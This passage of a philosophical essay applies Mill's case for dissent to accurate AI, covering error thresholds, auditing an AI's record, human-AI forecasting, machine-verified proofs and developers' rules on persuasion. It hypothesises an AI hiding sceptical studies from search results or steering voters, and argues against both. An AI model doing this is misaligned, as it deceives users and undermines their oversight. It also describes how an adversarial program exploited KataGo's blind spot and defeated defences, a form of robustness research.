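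The AI may be less accurate on disputed questions than it is overall. If it were right on only 80% of them, the hurdle would be 4*c* instead of 19*c*.

The harm dissent does depends largely on what dissenters have the power to do. AIDS denialists who wrote pamphlets wasted some doctors' time, but when President Mbeki acted on their views, hundreds of thousands of people died as a result. A society can limit this harm by letting people argue against a treatment without letting them withhold it from others.

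The case for dissent also depends on the number of dissenters. Suppose that each dissenter does one unit of harm when the AI is right, and that the AI is right 95% of the time. If 300 dissenters, or 30% of the public, would expose an error 20% of the time, their dissent does more good than harm on average only if an uncorrected error would do more than 28,500 units of harm. If ten well-informed dissenters would expose it 15% of the time, the threshold is about 1,270 units. On these assumptions, the case for keeping a few capable sceptics is much stronger than the case for keeping 30% of the public in error.

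People can also disagree about the values of *c* and *L*. *Mill and milquetoast*, by the philosopher David Lewis, describes an Inquisitor who wants to maximise happiness, as Mill did, but believes that heresy does terrible harm. The Inquisitor could accept every step of the calculation and still conclude that persecution would increase happiness. Lewis suggests making sure that persecution fails, because even the Inquisitor would see no use in failed persecution. An AI that misjudged the harm a view does would be in the Inquisitor's position, so it shouldn't set *c* and *L* alone.

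Mill made a related point about beliefs that people protect because they are useful. Whether a belief is useful, he argued, is as open to dispute as whether it is true. Ten, in the chapter available on The Victorian Web, thinks this proves less than Mill supposed. A government might ban claims that one race is stupid on the grounds that they would start riots, while leaving everyone free to argue about whether they would. Any riots would probably happen whether or not the claims were true, so people could debate the danger without debating the claims about race.

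### Losses that nobody can undo

An error does more damage the longer it lasts and the harder it is to repair. A school district that reduces class sizes on mistaken advice and discovers the error after ten years has wasted a decade of extra spending. If a country releases a modified insect on mistaken advice and it spreads across a continent, discovering the error may not help at all. At 99% accuracy and a one-in-ten chance that dissent exposes the error, *L* must exceed 990*c* for dissent to be worth preserving. The loss from an irreversible disaster could easily be that large, so even a very accurate AI might have good reason to preserve dissent.

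But dissent can cause irreversible losses too. South Africans died while their government questioned the cause of AIDS, and objections that delay action on climate change could also do irreversible harm. In such cases *c* is also very large, so *L* has to be compared with it. A defender of almost any fringe view can imagine some catastrophe that would follow if the view were true and nobody listened. If a huge imagined *L* were enough, the calculation would justify preserving almost every view. There must also be some reason to think that these particular dissenters could expose the error in time.

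Instead of keeping a large public minority, the country could often take the easier precaution of delaying the release and paying several teams to look for reasons against it. Dissenters would be useful on those teams because they already know the objections, and the delay would give them time to test those objections. This works only if waiting is safe, and it was not safe for AIDS patients.

### Who checks the AI's record

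The calculation treats the AI's accuracy as known, but measuring it gets harder as people come to rely on the AI. If examiners take their answer key from the AI, it will score 100% no matter how often it is wrong.

A small amount of copying can spoil a test of the AI's accuracy. Suppose that examiners who are right 70% of the time compare the AI's yes-or-no answers with their own, and that their errors are independent of the AI's. They will agree with a 95% accurate AI on 68% of questions and with an 80% accurate AI on 62%. Anyone who knows the examiners' accuracy can calculate the AI's accuracy from the rate of agreement. But if the examiners copy the AI's answer on about 16% of questions without disclosing it, their agreement with the weaker AI rises to 68%, and it appears to be 95% accurate.

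People who keep judging for themselves are therefore useful even if they are wrong 30% of the time and never win an argument with the AI, because their answers provide a check on the AI that it did not produce itself. Outcomes are a better check where they exist, because they don't depend on what anyone believed.

The physicist David Deutsch, writing in Nautilus, asks whether anyone can be infallibly right about the probability that they are right. An AI's claim to be 95% accurate might itself be mistaken, and so might an auditor's report that confirms it. The figure can still be useful, just as people sensibly prefer a doctor's opinion to a passing stranger's without a perfect measure of how accurate either is. But it needs fresh checks, especially after a developer changes the system or people start asking it new kinds of questions.

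An AI with a good record on checkable questions may not be as reliable on moral ones. Its skill with facts and logic should help it avoid some moral mistakes, since many begin with a factual error or an inconsistency. But other moral mistakes come from wrong premises. If training had given an AI a wrong idea of whose interests count, that error would not make any of its forecasts fail. Marcus Aurelius was as well informed as anyone of his time and still misjudged the Christians.

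AI systems do worse on conditional forecasts, which shows that skill can fail to carry over even between similar kinds of forecast. Forecasting elections and deciding whether people may eat animals are much less alike, so the AI's accuracy on moral questions, *a*, is unknown. This doesn't make moral dissenters likely to be right, but it means we can't assume the 19-to-1 odds against them that a proven accuracy of 95% would imply.

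### Beating superhuman Go programs

The sum also depends on *r*, the chance that dissent exposes an error. People who are right 70% of the time may sometimes be able to correct an AI that is right 95% of the time, as an example from the board game Go suggests. KataGo, a Go program, plays far better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes how researchers trained a second program solely to beat it. The attacking program doesn't play Go well, but it gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then surrounds the ring, and KataGo doesn't detect the danger until it is too late to save the stones. The attack worked even when KataGo searched as many as ten million positions before each move. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned to carry it out without a computer and convincingly beat several superhuman programs.

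Repairs helped only partly. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested three defences: training on hand-made examples of the attack, repeated training against new attackers, and a different neural network design. Freshly trained attackers overcame all three. KataGo's developer had also been adding examples of the attack to the program's training, but a new version of the attack still won 65% of its games against the December 2023 model. After the developer added examples of that version, another won 56% of its games against the May 2024 model, although KataGo was searching 16 times as many positions per move. These win rates are lower than the original attack's, so the training had made KataGo harder to beat. But a human player would easily handle all the positions that defeated it.

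A very high average score can therefore hide mistakes that much weaker players would never make. That supports Mill, but the way researchers found the weakness complicates the case for dissent. They built a program that played against KataGo again and again, and the human expert copied what it had found. No human player had suspected that KataGo misjudged rings of stones and argued the point. Each game of Go also ends with a clear winner, so nobody could deny the error. On a question like class size, a critic can't replay the case thousands of times, and the AI's error may never be proved. *r* may thus be high where people search hard and can check the result, and close to zero where they only hold a different opinion.

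### What a less accurate judge can add

Less accurate people can also help because they know things the AI doesn't. The MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides *John Stuart Mill wrap up* (2023) give an example by the philosopher Hrishikesh Joshi. Abe, Beth and Candice all know that a dam has good materials and sound engineering. Only Abe knows that rainfall has been unusually high, only Beth knows that the spillway is badly designed, and only Candice knows that nobody has maintained the output pipes. Each reasonably believes that the dam will hold, but anyone who knew all five facts would expect it to break. An AI that had read only the engineering reports would make the same mistake as the three of them.

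Joshi uses the example to argue that people have a duty to speak their minds. The example is weaker support for preserving dissent, because nobody in it dissents. A habit of asking people what they know would save the dam, and an AI could do that very well. Dissenters are still useful here because they have a motive to look for awkward facts and report them without being asked.

Even without special knowledge, a weaker judge can improve a stronger one's answers if the two make different mistakes. In *Bayesian Modeling of Human–AI Complementarity* (2022), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues had people and image-recognition programs identify the same blurred pictures and rate their confidence. A person and a program together could do better than two people or two programs, even if one was less accurate than the other, as long as the gap in accuracy was not too large. The less correlated their confidence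 was, the larger the gap could be.

A simplified version of their condition fits the running case. Treat each judge's evidence on a yes-or-no question as a score, positive for yes and negative for no, with random errors that follow a bell curve. The AI's score is centred 1.64 standard deviations on the correct side of zero, which makes it right 95% of the time. The person's is centred 0.52 on the correct side, which makes them right 70% of the time. If *d*₁ and *d*₂ are these two distances and *ρ* is the correlation between the errors, the best weighted combination of the scores has a distance *D*, where

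*D*² = (*d*₁² + *d*₂² − 2*ρd*₁*d*₂) / (1 − *ρ*²).

The person's view deserves positive weight only if *ρ*, the correlation between the person's errors and the AI's, is below *d*₂/*d*₁, which is about 0.32 here. If the errors are independent, combining the two views gives the right answer on 958 questions in 1,000, compared with 950 for the AI alone. This falls to 954 at a correlation of 0.1 and 951 at 0.2, and the gain disappears at 0.32. Adding a second AI that was also 95% accurate, with errors correlated at 0.9 with the first, would give only 954, so an independent person who is much less accurate can improve accuracy more than a near-copy of the AI.

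This is consistent with the earlier result that a person with a 70% record should side with the AI in every disagreement, because that person gave only a yes or a no. The gain here comes from the few cases in which the person is very sure and the AI is not. It also depends on weighting the two scores correctly. A plain average would be right on only 937 questions, adding 13 errors instead of removing eight.

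Removing eight of 50 errors gives an *r* of about 16%. To break even, an uncorrected error would have to be about 119 times as harmful as needless dissent. If the AI were 99% accurate, the same person would remove only about one and a half of ten errors, and the ratio would be nearly 700. These figures assume one independent person and perfect weighting. Several independent people could do better, but if they had all received advice from the same AI, it could lead them to make the same errors.

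### Experiments with human-AI teams

Real teams usually fall short of this ideal. In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Combining the two helped when the people were better than the AI and hurt when the AI was better, as in the running case. The losses appeared in tasks that required a decision, while tasks that involved creating something, such as a piece of writing, had better results.

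The experiments predate the current systems, and they don't measure *r* directly. A team can catch several of the AI's errors and still score lower than the AI alone, because it overrules the AI more often when the AI is right. In many of the experiments, the person saw the AI's answer and then had the final say, which is a poor way to combine two judgements if the person can't tell when to overrule. A society could hear people's objections without letting each one override the AI, and the findings are much weaker evidence against that kind of dissent.

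Recent work on forecasting has mixed results. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) compared how well human experts and 20 language models predicted the success of new ventures. Combining the best expert's forecasts with the best model's gave a correlation of 0.67 with the actual results, lower than the best model's alone. Groups of models also did worse than the best model, as did all the experts and models combined. The paper allows that people and AI might still gain from working together while they form their forecasts.

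*AIA Forecaster* (2025) tested an AI system that was less accurate than prices on prediction markets, which reflect the bets of many traders. Combining the system's forecasts with the prices still gave better results than the prices alone, so the less accurate source must have contained some information that the more accurate one lacked.

The value of another view seems to depend on whether its errors differ from the group's. A survey of the field, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), reports that a weaker forecaster with uncorrelated errors can add more than a stronger one that repeats what the group already has. Discussion made AI models more accurate when the models were different, but not when they were copies of the same model. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) makes a similar case for combining weaker models, using questions from ForecastBench.

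Outside the laboratory, the value of human judgement depends on the setting. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) reviews a large retail experiment in which human input improved demand forecasts in stable markets and over long horizons. It also describes a bakery where AI support made sales forecasts more accurate and reduced waste, but total sales fell. A baker who objected to the forecasts might have been right about the business even while misjudging the next day's demand.

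Whether people form their judgement before or after seeing the AI's answer can also matter. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports that human-AI accuracy improves when people and the AI judge independently and a rule then combines their answers. Someone who reads the AI's answer first may still disagree, but their judgement is no longer fully independent.

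## The case for dissent even when the AI is right

Suppose smaller classes do raise earnings, so the sceptics have no error to expose. Mill thought people would still lose something if the sceptics disappeared. This part of his argument is about how people hold a true belief, so it would apply even if the AI never made a mistake.

### Living truth and dead dogma

On Macleod's reading, Mill counts a true belief as knowledge only if the person can connect it to its grounds and implications, argue against the alternatives and answer objections. Mill called a belief held in this way a "living truth" and one held by rote a "dead dogma". By this standard, a parent doesn't know that small classes raise earnings if her only reason for believing it is that an AI told her so, even though she is right.

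The argument has four steps:

1. A rational being should hold a truth together with its grounds.
2. On most subjects, knowing the grounds includes knowing how to answer objections.
3. People keep that ability by facing objections from opponents who believe them.
4. Without opponents, people forget the grounds of a belief and eventually its meaning.

Mill defended the second step by pointing out that evidence on most subjects can seem to support more than one conclusion. Even in astronomy, people don't understand their reasons for thinking that the Earth circles the sun until they can say why the sun doesn't circle the Earth. "He who knows only his own side of the case, knows little of that," he wrote. He thought 99 in 100 educated people were in this position, including many who could argue fluently for what they believed.

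The third step is why he wanted real opponents. A student who hears the other side only from her own teachers, along with their refutation, never feels its full force. She has to hear it from people who defend it in earnest.

Mill's main example for the fourth step was the Christianity of his own day. Christians said they believed that the poor are blessed and that people should not judge one another, but he thought hardly one in a thousand tested their conduct against such rules. The early Christians had to defend their faith against hostile neighbours, and they lived by it. Mill wrote that teachers and learners "go to sleep at their post" once their creed has no opponents.

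The difference between the two groups has another possible explanation. People who joined a persecuted sect had chosen it at great risk, while most Victorian Christians had inherited their religion. Converts would probably take a doctrine more seriously than their distant descendants even if arguing with opponents had no effect on anyone. Mill noticed the difference between adopting a creed and inheriting it, but he treated it as part of the same decline.

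### What understanding is worth

Understanding why a belief is true helps people apply it. A head teacher who knows that small classes work by giving each pupil more of the teacher's attention can foresee that they will work less well if inexperienced teachers take the extra classes. She couldn't foresee this if she knew only that small classes work. But she could also ask the AI about her own school, and the better it answers such questions, the less she needs to work out for herself, though she would still have to know enough to ask.

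Understanding also makes a true belief harder to dislodge. Mill observed that beliefs without grounds tend to give way "before the slightest semblance of an argument". A person who took the right answer from an accurate AI without understanding it might drop it after an hour with a persuasive but less accurate one. So even someone who cares only about true beliefs has a reason to want people to understand them.

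How much dissent this could justify depends on the value of a true belief held by rote. Count a true belief held with understanding as 1, a false belief as 0 and a true belief held by rote as *v*. Suppose that while the sceptics remain, 700 people in every 1,000 are right about class size, and 40% of those 700 understand why. If everyone defers to the AI, all 1,000 are right but only 10% understand. The totals are

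280 + 420*v* with dissent, and 100 + 900*v* without it.

Preserving dissent is better only if *v* is below 0.375. Even if deference destroyed all understanding, *v* would have to be below about 0.48. The percentages are invented, but they show that someone who thinks a truth held by rote is worth more than half as much as one that is understood should not want 300 people to stay wrong for the sake of the rest. For a mother taking a drug that protects her baby from HIV, *v* is close to 1, because the drug works whether or not she understands it. It may be much lower for a voter who has to weigh smaller classes against other uses of the money.

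### Who needs to understand, and whether they need opponents

Nobody can fully understand the reasons for every truth they accept. Mill considered the objection that ordinary people could leave difficult arguments to experts, as long as somebody could answer them. The Catholic Church of his time had roughly this arrangement, in which priests could read heretical books to refute them, while lay people needed special permission. Mill replied that somebody still has to answer the objections, which is possible only if someone is free to state them.

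That reply is weaker against an AI that can both think of objections and answer them. But the parent, the head teacher and the school board would depend on it for all their reasons as well as the conclusion. A more modest requirement seems reasonable, that some people understand each important truth and that people understand the questions they have to decide themselves. The school board would have to know why small classes help and what the sceptics say, but the pupils' grandparents would not.

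It is less clear that the board members would need to meet a sincere sceptic. Cosmos Institute's *AI doesn’t seek truth, people do*, an essay that applies Mill to AI, argues that they would, because understanding often comes from facing someone who strongly believes we are mistaken and whose passion brings out reasons that persuade people in practice. The essay concedes that having to defend a false belief can also make it more coherent and persuasive.

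Mill recognized that people also come to understand things through experience. He wrote that people hear proverbs all their lives and often grasp what one means only after a painful experience. He thought they would have understood more of it, sooner, if they had heard informed people argue for and against it. But a teacher who has taught classes of 15 and of 35 may understand why class size matters better than any debater does. It would take experiments to find out how much mistaken dissent improves people's thinking.

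### Mill on questions that people have settled

If understanding needs opponents, some people might have to stay in error so that others can appreciate the truth. Mill raised this objection and answered, "I affirm no such thing." He expected the number of undisputed doctrines to keep growing as mankind improved, and thought human well-being could almost be measured by the number and importance of uncontested truths. He considered the end of serious controversy healthy when the settled opinion was true and dangerous when it was false.

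Mill thought the benefit of universal agreement outweighed the loss of opponents, but he still called that loss "no trifling drawback". He therefore wanted teachers to find a substitute for controversy that would make the difficulties of a question as vivid to a student as if "a dissentient champion, eager for his conversion" were pressing them. Socrates had done this by questioning people until they saw that they didn't understand what they claimed to believe. Medieval universities had done something similar by making students defend a thesis against objections, though Mill disliked the way those debates took their premises from authority. He complained that the education of his own day had nothing comparable.

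This passage limits the living-truth argument, which gives an AI no reason to keep anyone in error about a settled truth. An AI that worked to keep AIDS denialists in their beliefs, so that everyone else would remember the evidence, would be sacrificing the denialists' interests to other people's education. Mill thought that if some sceptics exist anyway, we should thank them for doing work we would otherwise have to do ourselves. An AI could follow that advice by leaving them alone and reporting their arguments fairly.

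The argument gives the AI a reason to present the best case for a minority view, even one it is certain is false. For example, it could ask a student to answer the strongest objection before giving its own reply. The argument also counts against persuading people by whatever means work. If an AI persuades a sceptic by picking the story most likely to move him, he ends up with a true belief and a poor reason for it. An answer with no explanation has a similar defect, but the user can ask for the explanation.

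On class size, where the AI's credence is only 0.95, Mill's separate argument from fallibility still applies.

### Deference on moral questions

Few people would object to taking an AI's word for the melting point of lead, but many philosophers find it more troubling to take anyone's word for a moral conclusion, even a correct one. Alison Hills's *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009) describes Eleanor, who enjoys eating meat but realises that it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking them through, she asks a reliable friend, who tells her eating meat is wrong, and she believes it.

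Hills allows that Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong, but thinks Eleanor lacks moral understanding, which is a set of abilities. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow an explanation of it, give one in their own words, and apply the same reasons to a similar case. Eleanor couldn't say whether her friend's verdict also covers oysters, or eggs from well-treated hens. Hills thinks these abilities matter because acting well includes acting for the reasons that make an act right, and because people owe each other justifications for what they do. She distinguishes trusting a moral verdict from taking moral advice, in which a person listens to someone else's view and then assesses the reasons for herself.

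Paulina Sliwa's *In Defense of Moral Testimony* (2012) defends relying on other people's moral judgement. People often ask friends what they ought to do, and this can be responsible when the person asking is inexperienced or too involved to judge fairly. A manager deciding whether to dismiss a friend might well do better to trust an honest colleague than her own reasoning. A defender of testimony can also explain why Eleanor's case seems odd, since meat-eating is controversial and it is hard to tell whose judgement on it deserves trust.

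Robert Howell's *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference* (2014) describes an imaginary app that gives infallible answers to moral questions. Howell thinks relying on it would still be troubling, because a belief taken from the app might not connect with the user's other moral beliefs, feelings and motives. For example, a person could know from the app that an insult was cruel without feeling any reluctance to repeat it.

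These arguments are strongest when they concern a person's character and weaker when they concern a single decision that affects other people. If the manager would unjustly dismiss an employee by relying on her own judgement, the employee gains nothing from her having thought it through. She could follow the app's answer today and try to understand it afterwards, although she might never do so.

Moral understanding does not require disagreement either. A thousand people could each think carefully about eating meat and reach the same conclusion for good reasons. But if people reason for themselves and are right only 70% of the time, about 300 of them will be wrong. Hills's argument therefore gives a reason to tolerate dissent as a by-product of moral thinking, but not to value the 300 mistakes themselves. An AI can act on that reason by giving considerations along with any verdict.

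### Mathematics as a test case

In mathematics, people can sometimes be almost certain that a claim is true without understanding why. Mill made mathematics an exception to his argument that people need to hear from opponents to understand their own opinions, because in mathematics "all the argument is on one side". A student can understand why the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees without meeting anybody who denies it. Mathematical examples can therefore show whether understanding matters once the truth is secure, but they can't show that understanding needs dissenters.

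Until recently, even mathematicians had to rely on human readers to catch mistakes in a long proof. A formal proof breaks the argument into steps so simple that a computer can check each one. Lean, the best-known language for such proofs, checks them with a small program called a kernel. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that AI greatly sped up this work in the summer of 2026. In November the company Axiom Math announced a formal version of the classification of finite simple groups, a result with a proof tens of thousands of pages long that no human had fully understood. While formalising it, Axiom found 96 minor, correctable errors in 47 published papers.

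On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted complete Lean certificates for 42% of the problems in *On mass-produced math*. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, so error was still a concern for the release as a whole.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a cleaner test. The hypothesis concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which govern how prime numbers are spread out. The psychiatrist Fukui (2026) recounts in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* that the mathematician Levent Alpöge released the proof on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean, written with Anthropic's AI Claude. A four-page note came with it, and Alpöge said he had not yet mastered the surrounding mathematics. Within a day, dozens of people had rebuilt the proof on their own computers, and two organisations that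 maintain Lean and its library had certified it, but nobody had yet written out the whole argument for human readers.

The kernel can't check whether a formal statement means what people intended. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) lists this as a limit of all formal verification. An early Lean version of the Riemann hypothesis had this weakness. The zeta function is undefined at 1, but Lean assigned it a value there that nobody had deliberately chosen. If that value had been zero, the formal statement would have been false for a reason unrelated to prime numbers. Two mathematicians showed that the value was about −0.98, and the current version excludes the point. Experts had examined the statement long before Alpöge's proof arrived, so very little chance of error remained.

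### What mathematicians said was missing

The day after OpenAI's October release, the complexity theorist Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked for years towards proving the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems. The release included a proof with a Lean certificate. She found the paper so badly written that she couldn't read it without an AI's help, and its central construction struck her as "alien craziness", but she also thought there was a lot to learn from the AI that produced it.

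Several mathematicians said understanding was the purpose of mathematics. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Nicholas Williams wrote that "the end goal must always be human understanding", and Henry Wilton expected checking and digesting the proofs to take months. Many who hold this view cite the geometer William Thurston, who argued in 1994 that mathematicians produce human understanding rather than a list of certified theorems. *Truth, Beauty, and the Machine* (2026) distinguishes truth as a verdict that a statement holds, which is all a Lean certificate gives, from truth as insight into why it could not have been otherwise.

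The opposing view is that mathematics exists to find truths, whoever or whatever finds them. In *Navigating the AI crisis*, Aougab (2026) argues that if truth is the only goal, society should divide its mathematics budget by how much truth each recipient produces, whether that is a person, a computer model or a plank of wood. Aougab rejects this conclusion because he considers mathematics a human practice by definition. Someone who disagrees with that definition could accept the conclusion, at least for computer models.

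Others value understanding for the discoveries it leads to. Weatherall and Wolfson (2026), in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, discuss the philosopher Yehuda Rav's thought experiment about an oracle that can determine whether any mathematical statement is true. Rav thought such an oracle would be a disaster for mathematics, because people invent new concepts and methods while searching for proofs, and they would stop searching. Weatherall and Wolfson argue that generating correct proofs is not in itself a contribution to mathematics.

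Unlike Rav's oracle, the AI systems of 2026 produce proofs that contain new methods. They also build on their own results. Leech and colleagues note that one of OpenAI's October papers proved part of what the Riemann hypothesis says, and that four other papers in the same release cite it. Aaronson expects that people who understood the ideas in all 372 solutions could do many new things with them, which he considers a reason to keep human understanding central. He adds that this reason doesn't apply to anyone happy to let AI do the understanding and applying too. If AI can apply ideas to new problems, the case for human understanding has to be that it is valuable for its own sake or that it keeps people able to direct and check the work.

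The weeks after the Riemann proof suggest that people can build on a proof that a machine has verified but no human can read. *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026) calls such a proof "an intellectual dead end", but by 25 November, five days after the release, a compact edition of about 113,000 lines had appeared, roughly 150 times shorter than the original. Fukui also describes a 265-page guide for human readers, which still left 13 hypotheses unproved, and a proposal for a large collaboration to write a readable proof. He calls the missing explanation an "understanding debt". The certificate made that explanation easier to work out, since readers could start from a proof they knew to be correct.

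### Whether people will still learn to understand

Early-career researchers disagree about how much they would lose. In *Early career researcher responses to AI in math*, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs between 17 September and 8 October. Almost all replied before OpenAI's October release, so their answers reflect earlier AI results. The survey was informal, and its organisers warn against treating it as rigorous data.

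One respondent compared an AI proof to a solid bridge between two mountain peaks, which a person can cross without ever touching the rock in the valley below. "I know the proof is correct, but I don't know why it is correct," they wrote. Another had lost several weeks to an AI-generated paper that was relevant to a project but that none of its human authors could explain clearly. A third was relaxed about AI taking over discovery: "I just wanted to know, and however I get to know is fine." Some respondents were tired of hearing tenured professors praise understanding while younger mathematicians worried about finding jobs.

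Those worries are relevant to whether people will continue to understand mathematics. About 70% of respondents said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. One expected AI to reduce people's collective understanding of mathematics even if it became an oracle that could answer any question, because fewer people would get funding to study the subject. On this view, the AI's answers are less of a danger than universities deciding they no longer need people who understand them. Another respondent thought calculators had never stopped people who wanted to understand mathematics from taking the time to do so, and expected the same of AI.

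In *Mathematics of the Future* (2026), published the day before the release, Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch of MIT argue that mathematicians should not compete with machines at producing theorems, and should work to preserve people's capacity to understand and communicate mathematics. They want universities to rely less on published papers when hiring and training mathematicians, and more on talks, discussion and oral examinations. A candidate at an oral examination has to explain a proof to people who keep asking why each step works. That is close to the substitute for controversy that Mill wanted, and no examiner has to believe the theorem is false.

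## The case for stating a view without steering people to it

An AI can tell people what it thinks without trying to make them agree. It gives its view and reasons when asked, adds the best case for the minority position, and has no target for how many people should agree with it.

This position rules out campaigns of persuasion, which Mill allowed, so its defenders need an argument he didn't supply. One comes from democratic theory.

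### Knowing better and being in charge

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund asks why the people who know most about politics shouldn't rule. The case for letting them rule has three steps:

1. Some answers to political questions are better than others, whatever people happen to think.
2. Some people know those answers better than others do.
3. The people who know better should therefore have authority over everyone else.

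Estlund is willing to grant the first two but rejects the third. He calls inferring power from knowledge the "expert/boss fallacy", because an expert may well be right without being anyone's boss. A dentist who knows that a tooth should come out may not pull it without the patient's consent.

Estlund argues that political authority needs a justification that every qualified point of view could accept. Claiming that certain people know best fails that test, because reasonable people disagree about who knows best. He adds that a group chosen for its education might share a bias that does more harm than the education does good, even if nobody can identify the bias in advance. The same worry applies to an AI, since a single training process could leave it with an error that its track record doesn't reveal.

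On Estlund's argument, being right 95% of the time would not entitle an AI to set class sizes. The argument applies less clearly to persuasion, because persuading people is not giving them orders. To cover persuasion, it needs the further premise that influence on a large enough scale can amount to control. An AI that found and used the argument most likely to work on each voter would largely settle the vote, and the voters would never have agreed to that. The decision would still be theirs if the AI gave the same reasons openly to anyone who asked. Estlund's argument therefore supports distinguishing between answering questions and campaigning. It gives the AI no reason to keep quiet, since he doesn't deny that experts know things or that they may speak.

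The philosopher Jason Brennan takes the other side in *Against Democracy* (2016), arguing that citizens have a right to competent decisions because incompetent ones can deprive them of life or liberty. South Africa's AIDS policy is the kind of case he has in mind. Even people with no authority over President Mbeki had an excellent reason to try to change his mind.

A defender of the middle position can agree that the Treatment Action Campaign was right to campaign and still deny that an AI should do the same. The activists took a side openly, so their opponents could see this and reply. People who consult an AI for information trust it to inform them rather than to campaign. This argument is weakest in an emergency, when volunteering a warning might save lives. But an AI can give a brief, open warning without pressing the listener until she believes it.

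### Epistemic autonomy

The other main ground for restraint is epistemic autonomy, a person's standing to form beliefs by their own reasoning and choice of sources. People can exercise this autonomy while relying on others. A patient who compares track records and then decides to trust an AI about drug interactions is still governing her own beliefs. Zagzebski, who defended preemption, argued that a careful thinker will often choose to trust an authority.

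The AI should influence people only through their own judgement. If it tells a parent that researchers followed pupils into adulthood, she can ask how many they lost track of. But if it drops a sceptical study from her search results, it has made a choice for her without her knowledge.

Some interference with people's reasoning seems justified, though. In *Epistemic Paternalism* (1991), the philosopher Alvin Goldman pointed out that judges often keep a defendant's past crimes from jurors, who might give them too much weight and reach a less accurate verdict. An AI could offer the same excuse for hiding a misleading study.

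The courtroom has protections that a private conversation lacks. The rules of evidence are public, lawyers for both sides can contest a ruling, and a higher court can overturn it. Goldman's example shows that accuracy can sometimes take priority over autonomy, but it gives little support to an AI that hides evidence from people without their knowledge.

Respecting people's autonomy doesn't guarantee that dissent survives. If 1,000 people freely weighed the evidence on class size and all came to the same conclusion, no sceptics would remain, but nobody's autonomy would have suffered. Respecting autonomy rules out only some ways of reducing dissent.

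### What developers tell their models

Two leading developers have published instructions close to this middle position, Anthropic in its "constitution" for Claude and OpenAI in the "Model Spec" for its GPT models. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, contrasts the Spec's rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue. The two companies still agree on a good deal about whether a model should share its opinions.

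In the January 2026 version of Claude's constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to protect people's epistemic autonomy. That includes offering balanced perspectives where relevant, being wary of promoting its own views, and encouraging independent thinking over reliance on Claude. Claude may try to change people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument. If Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, Anthropic treats that as a sign that something has gone wrong.

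Anthropic compares Claude's position on divisive issues to that of a judge or civil servant, who serves people on every side. By default Claude doesn't volunteer opinions on such issues, and if someone asks, it may decline to give its view while acknowledging that it has one. This reticence applies mainly to questions such as the ethics of abortion, where informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, as it is on the shape of the Earth, Claude should say so plainly even if the answer is unwelcome. Anthropic also wants Claude to disagree with experts when it has good reason to, and to put the case for views it doesn't hold in terms their supporters would recognise.

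*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduces the five values around which OpenAI reorganised its Spec in October 2026. Two of them bear directly on dissent. One is honesty and transparency, which requires the model to tell the truth about its knowledge, its actions and its doubts, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The other is human agency, which is about helping people understand things and make their own choices. GPT approaches questions objectively by default. Users and developers can explicitly ask it to take a particular perspective, but it should not adopt one by guessing what they would like to hear.

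In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns that a model which "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines human agency by substituting its own judgement. GPT may point out a consequence the user has overlooked, but it must not treat its prediction of her eventual decision as a decision she has already made. The same rule prevents an AI from justifying steering as a way to save sceptics time, on the grounds that they would change their minds if they studied the evidence for a year. Even if most of them would, they haven't yet thought it through.

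An earlier version of the Spec, which OpenAI (2025) published in October 2025, set out in more detail when a model should take a stance:

- On factual questions, such as whether the Earth is flat, it should emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support.
- On most moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should explain the laws, norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance.
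- On fundamental violations of human rights, such as slavery and genocide, it should clearly state that they are wrong.

OpenAI also barred the model from political persuasion tailored to an individual. In one example, a father of two leaning towards a candidate asks the model to change his mind. The approved reply gives him relevant information and general arguments for the other candidate, but does not tailor them to his circumstances.

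Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI specifies the credence at which a disputed question counts as settled, so it is unclear how a model should treat the question of class size. Because the question is empirical, OpenAI's rule for facts favours giving the answer with the most support. But researchers still dispute the evidence, so a model following Anthropic's instructions could reasonably either give its view or withhold it. An AI with a credence of 0.95 could avoid that choice by stating its credence and describing the dispute.

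Sorting moral questions into open and settled ones also takes a moral judgement. In 1800, many educated people thought reasonable men could disagree about slavery. A model that used their categories would have described both sides without condemning slavery. Today's categories may contain a similar mistake.

These statements describe what the companies want, and a model may behave differently. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026).

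### Offering a range of answers

A model could follow all these instructions and still give everyone the same explanation. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore proposes judging models on epistemic diversity as well as accuracy. It defines epistemic diversity as the range of valid answers, explanations and lines of reasoning that a model makes available to its users. In tests in two domains, leading models often did badly because they repeatedly gave a small set of standard answers when many others were valid.

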